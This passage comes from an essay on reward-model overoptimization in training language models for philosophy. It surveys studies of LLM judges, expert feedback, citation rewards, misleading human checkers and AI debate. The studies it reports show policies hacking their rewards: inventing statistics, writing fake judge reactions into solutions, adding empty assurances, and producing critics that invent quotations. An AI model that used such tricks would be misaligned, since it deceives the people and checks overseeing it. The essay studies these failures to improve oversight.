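Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K misses some of the available improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Philosophical questions differ a lot, so p, the share of texts relevant to a given question, may be small. If p is 1%, the gain can be at most 2.7 standard deviations with 2,000 comparisons and 3.5 with 20,000.

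These are standard deviations of the rating, not of quality. In the toy model with s at 4, a gain of 2.7 in the rating corresponds to a gain of about 1.2 in quality. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the quality gain to about 1.5, while reducing s to 1 would raise it to 2.4 with no new comparisons. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should try to make ratings less prone to fashion before buying more of the same kind.

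Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted drafts from a fixed pool instead of training a policy, and they didn't use human raters. The theory assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The real gold scores they examined were somewhat skewed, but the formula still fitted.

### When the gold standard shares the fashion

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is the gap between the gold labels and what people really want. The riddle about the sponge shows this gap. Given 30,000 drafts, the small reward model picked an answer about a pothole, described as "a structural vulnerability" that lets in water. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so by the experiment's standard the extra drafts had produced a better answer. But nearly any human would say that the sponge was right and the pothole merely sounds technical.

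The same thing would happen with a panel of philosophers. If the people who rated the training data also rate the policy's outputs, a fashion they share raises both the reward model's score and the gold score. The fashion therefore won't make the measured curve fall, though model error still can. In the toy example, the panel's ratings would rise steadily, for a total gain of 4.0, even though quality dropped by 0.3.

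*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared three sources of preferences, using each both to label the training data and to judge the results. With human crowdworkers, and with a varied pool of 13 simulated raters whose labels included deliberate noise, quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With a single GPT-4 prompt, quality did not fall. That prompt agreed with people at least as well as the pool did, but its verdicts were much more consistent. The researchers think this consistency made the verdicts easier for a reward model to learn, and they warn that not seeing the fall would lead developers to optimise for too long.

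Consistency doesn't guarantee a rising curve. The gold model in the 2022 experiment was perfectly consistent, yet the smaller models didn't fully learn its preferences. But if a panel of like-minded philosophers is easier to learn from than a varied one, its curve may look better for that reason alone.

A panel of judges can give a model rising scores while its answers get much worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics without giving it the answers, using a language model's judgement of whether each solution was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different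 models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts could see the collapse because they knew the right answers. Showing the judge the answers to just 1% of the questions prevented most of it. Philosophy has no answer key for even 1% of its open questions. The nearest substitute may be arguments with a plain logical error, like the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia, but it isn't clear that a judge that gets those right would stay reliable on harder ones.

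Choosing a gold standard with a different background should help somewhat. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) picked outputs with one reward model and scored them with others, all trained on the same human preferences. Models from the same pretraining run as the first gave its choices higher scores than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors. Combining models from different runs reduced overoptimization more than combining models from the same run, but it didn't remove the errors they all shared.

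A similar check for philosophy would use two panels from different traditions. One would supply the training ratings, and the other would only judge the policy's outputs. If the second panel's ratings started to fall while the first panel's kept rising, the policy would probably be learning a taste specific to the first panel. The check would miss a fashion common to both traditions.

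## Training models against judges of writing and research quality

The answer about the pothole misled one gold standard by accident. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale described a policy that had learned to mislead their gold standard consistently. Like philosophical questions, the tasks in that experiment and several related ones have no answer key. They include general requests, short stories, research plans and research ideas. A strong language model usually takes the expert's place, so these experiments are better evidence of how faithfully a reward model copies its raters than of what human raters like.

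### Judges that reason and judges that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of LLM judge as sources of reward. A non-reasoning judge reads an output and immediately scores it from 0 to 9, while a reasoning judge writes out its thinking before giving a score.

The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. The researchers used its scores to create about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well, and were then trained to predict its scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard judge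 score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

With non-reasoning judges, the results matched the curves from Gao and colleagues. Most policies ended up with top scores from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but no judge size prevented it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge into giving high marks to outputs that didn't do what the user had asked. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn it about this pattern, but the judge still gave the outputs high marks.

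The outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the policy won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons. That put a small model from 2024 above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The policy scored only 39% on a set of harder prompts, but one trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 86%, about level with OpenAI's o3. Policies built from two other starting models did less well on the benchmark, so the discovery may depend partly on the starting model.

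No one could have predicted any of this from the usual test of a judge, which measures how well the judge agrees with the gold standard on a fixed set of outputs. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did training against it lead to high gold scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
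| Reasoning, 8 billion, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained to imitate that reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained to imitate that reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

The 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement of the five, but training against it still produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Researchers also tested the judge trained on philosophical critiques by measuring agreement on existing texts, so its good results don't show how well it would work when models are trained against it.

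The non-reasoning judges failed because of model error, since the gold judge rejected the outputs they scored highly. Training judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning seems to have removed much of that error. The policies then learned to exploit a flaw in the gold judge itself. This is closer to rater error, since the gold judge's verdict stayed the same even after a warning. If the researchers had relied on the gold scores without reading any outputs, they would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem.

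A philosopher would have spotted these outputs at once. Human experts probably have fewer weaknesses this crude, and a policy might need far longer to find a subtle one. But a developer who teaches a judge to reason like a philosopher should expect a similar shift, because as the judge makes fewer of the mistakes that philosophers would catch, the policy would be left to exploit the ones they would miss.

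### Going back to the expert

Another approach is to keep consulting the expert while the policy trains. Ye and Benton (2026) developed this approach in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* for fields where experts can judge the work well but can't read much of it. They name moral philosophy as one such field.

In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, planned the best first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project. The "expert" was a larger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, which wrote a detailed critique of each text and scored it out of 100. In each task, a copy of the small model served as the proxy, the low-compute reward model that scores the policy's work between expert evaluations.

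The basic loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy against the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall.
3. Collect the expert's critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use them to improve the proxy, and resume training.

Ye and Benton improved the proxy by rewriting its grading instructions or by fine-tuning it on the critiques. They measured success as a share of the gain from having the expert score everything. Full expert scoring took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans.

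| How the proxy learned | Stories: share of gain | Stories: expert grades saved | Plans: share of gain | Plans: expert grades saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates, only the expert's instructions | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Rewritten rubrics | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

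For the research plans, rewriting the rubric was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks, but each method had only one or two runs.

The study used a model as the expert, so it gives no figure for human hours, but a rough estimate is possible. The smallest fine-tuning runs started with 3,000 graded outputs and added 1,500 at each update. Human experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate each short critique in LMCA. At that rate, the first batch would take 250 to 750 hours, and probably more, because these outputs are long and each needs a written critique. That batch is also larger than the whole LMCA dataset.

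### Finding the point to stop

In the version with rewritten rubrics, the expert graded 100 new outputs after every 50 training steps. Training stopped if their average score had dropped by at least one standard deviation since the last checkpoint. These checks and the choice between candidate proxies took most of the expert's time. At the LMCA rate, human experts would need roughly 8 to 25 hours for each check.

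The more successful fine-tuning runs updated the proxy at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without any search for a stopping point. This worked because the fine-tuned proxies were harder to exploit.

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict the turning point with fewer checks. They measured how well the proxy's scores correlated with the expert's among outputs for the same prompt. The correlation helped them choose between proxies, but it was sometimes positive while the expert's scores were falling. Measuring it reliably took about 1,000 samples. A more direct estimate, calculated from the training updates, mostly predicted gains when the expert's scores were falling. Runs with the same data but different random seeds started to overoptimise at different times, so a developer couldn't find the stopping point once and reuse it.

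Checking with the expert protects only against model error. The story grader was instructed to dislike clichés and "explicit philosophical musings", and a policy that recovers 100% of the gain has learned to satisfy that taste about as well as it would have by training on the expert's own scores. This doesn't show that readers would enjoy the stories more. Likewise, if a panel of philosophers shared a fashion, checking with them would never trigger a stop.

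Even with the expert scoring everything, long training led to mode collapse, where a model keeps producing much the same output, and Ye and Benton stopped the training manually. One possible reason for the collapse is that the expert graded each text separately, so its grades couldn't reflect how repetitive the texts had become. Philosophers who rate one argument at a time could easily miss that a policy answers every question by, say, distinguishing two senses of a word. Showing them twenty of its arguments together would be an easy precaution.

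### Written reasons last longer than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores without the critiques. The policy overoptimised against this proxy within 200 steps, and did so again after each update to the proxy. With the same amount of data, a proxy trained on only the critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

This fits the result from Liu and colleagues, where training against a judge led to high gold scores only when that judge had learned the gold judge's reasoning. Both experiments suggest that the existing judge of philosophical critiques would be one of the easier kinds to exploit, because it predicts a single digit without reasoning first. Its creators had practical reasons for that design, and no one has trained a policy against it. Building a judge that is harder to exploit would probably require philosophers to write down why they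 gave each mark.

In philosophy, written reasons have another advantage over a bare score like 0.4, because other people can question them. If a philosopher writes that an argument "ignores the recent literature", a second reader can ask which paper matters and why. But a proxy that imitates the reasons will also imitate the bad ones, so someone would have to question them before training.

### Learning one researcher's taste

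In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) asked two PhD researchers and three language models to rate the same 2,000 research ideas, which other models had written in response to 400 real requests. They trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and tested how often it could tell which of two ideas a given rater preferred. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Reward model trained on ratings by | Correct on researcher 1's preferences | Correct on researcher 2's preferences |
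|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two researchers had similar tastes, so a reward model trained on one's ratings predicted the other's nearly as well. Models trained on Haiku's or Gemini's ratings did much worse. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The language models gave each idea seven scores while the researchers gave one overall mark, and the corresponding reward models also read different material. Still, these figures are a reason to be cautious about any experiment that uses a language model in place of a human expert, including Ye and Benton's.

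Philosophers could use the same method to separate their personal tastes from their shared ones. If a reward model trained on one philosopher's judgments can't predict another's, much of what it learned is probably personal. What does carry over could still be a shared fashion.

Gu and colleagues then trained a small policy for each rater and asked the same rater to choose between its ideas and GPT-4.1's, without saying which was which. One rater preferred their own policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. If neither had a preference, a combined split at least this uneven would happen about one time in six, so the human result is encouraging but weak.

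The training included two safeguards. Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it to remove promotional wording and unsupported certainty. A separate judge then deducted points if the idea misdescribed earlier work, repackaged it, or was impractical, unimportant or incoherent. The researchers tested the safeguards on the policy trained for Terra by removing one at a time and using Terra to compare the results with those of the full system.

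| Removed from training | Terra preferred the full system |
|---|---|
| The separate quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| The reward model for Terra's taste | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

Without the quality judge, the policy trained to match Terra's taste produced ideas that Terra nearly always rejected, which is a severe case of model error. The effect of neutral rewriting was small enough to be due to chance.

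In philosophy, neutral rewriting would remove some fashion cues and leave others. It should remove "rightly" from the dressed-up sleepwalker argument. It would probably keep the reference to Strawson and the phrase "regulative control", because both look like content. It would probably also keep "plausibly" and "it would seem", since it targets overconfidence and these are hedges. The quality judge looks more useful, especially if one of its questions were whether the argument relies on the work it cites.

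Gu and colleagues set out to match a researcher's preferences, without assuming there is one right standard for a good idea. Given that aim, rater error doesn't count as a failure. That makes sense for a tool that helps one person choose projects, but a model meant to make progress in philosophy has to do more than match its user's preferences.

### Citations as the reward

Other researchers have trained reward models to predict citations, which replaces the expert panel's judgment with that of the whole research community. This is the most direct case of using popularity as a reward.

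In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the preprint site arXiv. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, but one had clearly more citations. A judge model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward for picking the more-cited paper. The larger of the judge's two main versions was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training, and did equally well on papers published after its training data ended.

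The researchers then used the smaller version to train policies that propose follow-up ideas to existing papers. For each paper, the policy wrote eight ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons it won. After training, the larger policy's ideas beat those of the untrained policy in 81.5% of cases, according to a majority vote of three leading language models.

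But the language models that voted were asked which idea would have more citations, so the result shows that the policy got better at writing ideas that look citable to them. A policy trained with a judge that had no extra training already won 73% of the time, so the real citation data added less than the headline figure suggests.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sorted computer science papers into five bands by citations per year. They extracted a research goal and an idea from each paper, and trained a reward model to predict the band from these. It chose the right band 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5. They then trained a policy to propose ideas for a given goal. By majority vote, three OpenAI models judged 52% of its ideas impactful compared with the real paper's idea, up from 31% before training. GPT-4.1 approved 82%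 of the ideas and GPT-5.1 only 20%, but both rated the trained policy above the untrained one.

One published example looks a lot like learned fashion. Given the same goal, the untrained model introduced no new acronyms, a version trained to imitate real papers introduced one, and a version trained on predicted citations introduced six, starting with a name for the whole system. This last proposal also included claims of state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, although nobody had run the experiment. Kale and colleagues consider it more concrete and technically detailed, and they have a point, since several of the acronyms stand for parts of a real design. We can't tell from one example which of these features increased the reward.

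### Whether popularity was separated from quality

Tong and colleagues tried hardest to rule out simple explanations for their judge's improvement. They tested it on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs with very similar topics. Training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge wasn't merely recognising famous authors or popular subjects.

They also tested it on other measures of success. In 88.5% of pairs, it picked the paper that conference reviewers had scored higher, which suggests that it had learned something about quality. But it also picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs, and the researchers point out that attention doesn't measure scientific quality. In both tests the two papers usually had very different scores, which made them easier to tell apart. Good papers tend to be popular, so a model could pass both tests by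 judging either quality or popularity.

A better test would use papers on which reviewers' opinions and citation counts disagree, such as ones that reviewers admired but few people cited. A judge of quality should agree with the reviewers more often than a judge of popularity would.

The judge's written reasoning gives some idea of what it relies on. When it compared a technical report on Google's Gemini 2.5 with a research paper on extracting information from text, it partly relied on Google's "brand power". It also preferred a report on a popular kind of language model training to a paper with formally verified proofs, and the researchers praised the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". Both predictions were correct. Citations depend on publicity and trends, so a judge that predicts citations well has to consider them.

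This makes citation rewards different from expert ratings. The judge may predict citations accurately, but the people who cited a paper never rated it as good. Many would probably agree, if asked, that some heavily cited work in their field is weak. By the definition used earlier, this gap between citations and experts' own judgments is model error, and a panel of experts could catch it by rating the policy's ideas. Any fashion that the panel shares with the field would remain as rater error. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues ran this check with human experts, although both acknowledge that citations are biased.

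Tong and colleagues defend their approach with David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as such a verdict. But an expert panel is closer to what Hume described, because he required judges to be practised and free from prejudice, while anyone who publishes a paper can add a citation, even one copied from someone else's reference list.

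Citation counts would probably be a worse reward in philosophy than in computer science. Computer scientists often cite a method because they used it, which is some evidence that it works. Philosophers often cite an argument because they think it is wrong, and an interesting mistake can attract more replies than a sound argument that leaves little to add. A policy trained on citation counts might therefore learn to write provocative arguments.

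The community's standards also change. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on publication records instead of citations. When they tested this on older records in management research, the signal lasted but the standard for quality had drifted, so they recommend regular retraining. Retraining keeps a reward model in line with the field's current standards, even if those standards get worse. A reward model trained on Oxford philosophy in the 1950s would have favoured close attention to ordinary words, and one retrained a generation later would have favoured something else. Both could have been highly accurate, whether or not the philosophy had improved.

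## Whether checkers are misled, and whether an opposing AI helps

The simplest safeguard against a bad reward model is to have people check what the policy writes. This works less well if training also makes the policy's mistakes harder to spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The best-known attempt to measure this effect on human checkers had serious flaws.

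### Wrong answers that people accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two tasks with answer keys so that they could count the checkers' mistakes. In the first, the policy chose one of two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. In the second, the policy wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the human checkers, who typically tried two or three simple inputs.

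People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who checked the story answers could read the story but had only three minutes to decide. The ten students who checked the programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
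|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on verdicts about arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies got hardly any better at the tasks, yet the share of their outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on those from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval.

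Before training, the policy's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One checker accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the policy had made up. The trained policy's programs were harder to read, so the students checking them relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

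By the earlier definitions, much of this is model error. The answer key for the stories came from people who read without a time limit. More time should therefore have helped the checkers catch many of the mistakes, but it wouldn't remove a shared taste.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work, but when they ran the code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They explain why in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

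The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The code also cut the policy's copy of each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

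The three researchers then gave both models the full story, replaced the Llama 2 policy with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll also reintroduced the missing-text flaw while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but it can't fully explain the original reward hacking, although they say in their summary that it does. The older model or the lack of a reasoning step must also have contributed, and they didn't have the computing time to find out which.

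They re-ran only one of the three settings, the story task with the general reward model, and didn't repeat the human experiments. They also found that the code cut short about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would partly explain why the students found them hard to read.

The three still consider it plausible that RLHF can teach models to mislead people, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large. Their re-analysis doesn't overturn the finding that people with the story in front of them accepted more wrong answers from these policies. The 2024 study is therefore decent evidence that this can happen when a policy trains against a judge that can't check its claims, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this result.

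Wen and colleagues told the re-analysts that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real checkers can't read everything either. Their paper should have mentioned this, but the reason is somewhat persuasive in philosophy. A rater who reads "Following Strawson" rarely has the essay open, and the reward model is rarely given it. Developers could supply the cited passage along with the argument, which would help catch citations that don't support the claim, though no passage would settle whether blame requires the ability to do otherwise.

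Past experiments may also overstate how well human checkers will do in future. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people check AI outputs, and found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Rewarding a second AI for objecting

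In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone would recognise it when the other AI pointed it out.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward.) One Gemini model wrote a solution to a competition-style maths problem as the proposer, then attacked that solution as the critic, in at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. A weaker Gemini model read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the proposer, for example, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

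In the baseline runs, which had no critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to write imaginary reactions from the judge and an opponent into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such reactions.

One problem was about a secretary who receives nine letters during the day, each placed on top of the pile, and always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task was to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may receive it later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the policy's solution, which included remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", although no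 critic called Bob took part.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, which was 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Ye and Benton had the same difficulty.

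There were three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch to train the proposer. Slower training may therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but probably not all of it, because accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held.

Two smaller results are discouraging for philosophy. In a preliminary test without a critic, reward hacking developed faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions, as raters usually do, than when it saw one at a time. When the policy trained on only a fifth of the problems, its reward also rose faster, and its accuracy on new problems was worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. Fashion cues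 may carry over between questions just as easily. The phrase "on one natural reading" fits nearly any argument, but a reply to Frankfurt helps with only a few. Since philosophers have rated few arguments, a policy trained on those ratings could well learn the phrases first.

### Critics that play to the judge

The critic earns its reward by persuading the judge, whether or not its objection is right. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even in runs with instructions to be an "honest broker". In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed.

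Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before voting and had to explain itself in fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals. Letting the proposer reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. The researchers think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit restrains them, but it can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

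In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. Developers would discard the critic after training, so on this view its honesty matters only if it affects what the proposer learns.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, ran a similar experiment on easier maths problems. Their critic learned to attack every solution with stock complaints such as "not sufficient as a proof", and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway, which supports Brown-Cohen and Kenton. But philosophy has its own stock complaints, such as that an argument begs the question or runs together two senses of a word. These are sometimes right, but they sound plausible against almost any argument, and philosophers often couldn't check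 which ones were false the way Wells and colleagues could.

### When a critic would expose fashion

None of these experiments involved philosophy, but the dressed-up sleepwalker argument shows how a critic could help. It might write:

> Strawson explains excuses by the absence of ill will, not by lack of control, so the essay doesn't support the premise. The argument would be the same without the citation. It also leaves Frankfurt's objection to its first premise unanswered.

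This would fit easily within a 100-word limit, and a judge with the essay at hand could check it. The effect on training would depend on what the judge did next. Suppose that an empty citation adds 0.4 to the reward if nobody challenges it and costs c if the critic exposes it, which happens with probability p. On average, the citation is then worth

0.4 × (1 − p) − c × p

If the judge ignores exposed citations, the penalty c is 0, and adding an empty citation still raises the expected score unless the critic catches every one. If c is 0.4, adding one lowers the expected score once the critic catches more than half. The judge therefore has to mark empty citations down. Kenton and colleagues used a strict rule, telling their judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. For philosophy, a milder rule would make more sense, such as requiring an argument to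 explain what it takes from each work it cites.

Evasive hedges need a different method. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people in which a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, they propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes the claim and letting the opponent question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the critic asks which "natural reading" it meant, it has to commit to one or risk contradicting the debater. A hedge that names the weak premise would easily withstand this questioning.

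This assumes that the judge objects to empty citations and evasive hedges. If the judge has learned to favor references to Strawson, the critic's best attack on the plain version of the argument may be that it "fails to engage with the literature". The proposer would then learn to add the citation, and debate would reinforce the fashion. This seems the most serious objection to relying on debate here, because the critic's reward comes entirely from the judge.

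Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate reliably helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic trained on the same philosophers' ratings as the judge might be no better than the judge at spotting the fashions they share. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a discussion of the work, adds that critics from the same model family as the judge may miss the same errors. The DeepMind experiment used only Gemini models.

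Even a critic that detects the problem may fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the true answers. One learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, improved slowly.

Researchers also disagree about how much the critic's training matters. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that extra rounds of debate reduced judge hacking but that optimising the critic added almost nothing. In preliminary DeepMind runs, using a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer worked no better than using no critic. The two groups used different tasks and optimisation methods, so both results could be right.

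### Arguments too tangled to refute

A critic can also fail even when everyone is judging honestly. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. They give the example of a debate about whether a certain enormous number is prime. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove by another method that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But saying which one would require factoring the number, which was far beyond any computer at the time.

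Barnes and Christiano found that they could also construct such arguments in ordinary language, for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that an honest debater might make, that would support the conclusion, and that has about an even chance of being true even if the conclusion is false. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater has useful falsehoods hidden among reasonable claims.

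Suppose such an argument has 40 steps and one is wrong. A critic who picks a step at random has a 2.5% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the critic can honestly say only that each step has a 97.5% chance of being right, which makes the argument sound reliable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that in older forms of debate, a dishonest debater could use this tactic to force a draw.

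In philosophy, even a short argument can cause this trouble. Anselm's ontological argument takes only a few sentences to get from the idea of a being than which nothing greater can be conceived to the conclusion that God exists. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure the argument is fallacious than to say exactly where the fallacy lies. Philosophers have offered several diagnoses, and each has its critics.

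Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose putting the burden on the proposer. The proposer divides the argument into smaller claims, and the critic assigns each a probability. The proposer must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a mistake, the critic wins, so obfuscation no longer pays. Under certain assumptions, they prove that an honest critic can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest proposer uses. (A 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem.)

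Some correct arguments also lose, namely those whose conclusions could change with tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. This seems an acceptable drawback for most philosophy, where an argument that works only if dozens of vague premises are almost certain deserves suspicion. Spinoza's *Ethics* would be at a disadvantage, because it derives more than two hundred propositions from definitions and axioms.

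The method may not work as well in practice as in theory. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained language models to play this game on long reasoning tasks and found that the incentives were misaligned, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The proofs also rely on human judgement to settle the simplest claims. A debate about the sleepwalker might end with the claim that it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't avoid, and a shared taste could influence how people judge that claim too. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) argues more generally that a safety guarantee for debate has to hold even if the human judges are systematically wrong.

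### Judging debate without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues could tell that debate was working because they knew the right answers. In philosophy, a developer would see only the judge's verdicts. If the proposer's reward stopped rising, the developer couldn't tell from the reward alone whether the critic was preventing the proposer from exploiting the judge or had learned to defeat good arguments.

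For tasks like these, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking the results with a more powerful judge kept out of training. That should catch tricks that work only on the small judge. It is less likely to catch a preference that both judges learned from similar writing. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained also misled a judge it had never trained against. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect outside mathematics.

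Debate may suit philosophy better than maths in one respect, because a judge of philosophical arguments can take marks off for a flaw without knowing the right conclusion. The maths judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem itself. A developer could also use the ratings from Cooper and colleagues to reward critics for objections that experts would rate highly, instead of for winning. This should discourage capital letters and stock complaints, though it would also bring the experts' tastes back into the reward.

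## Tests that need no answer key

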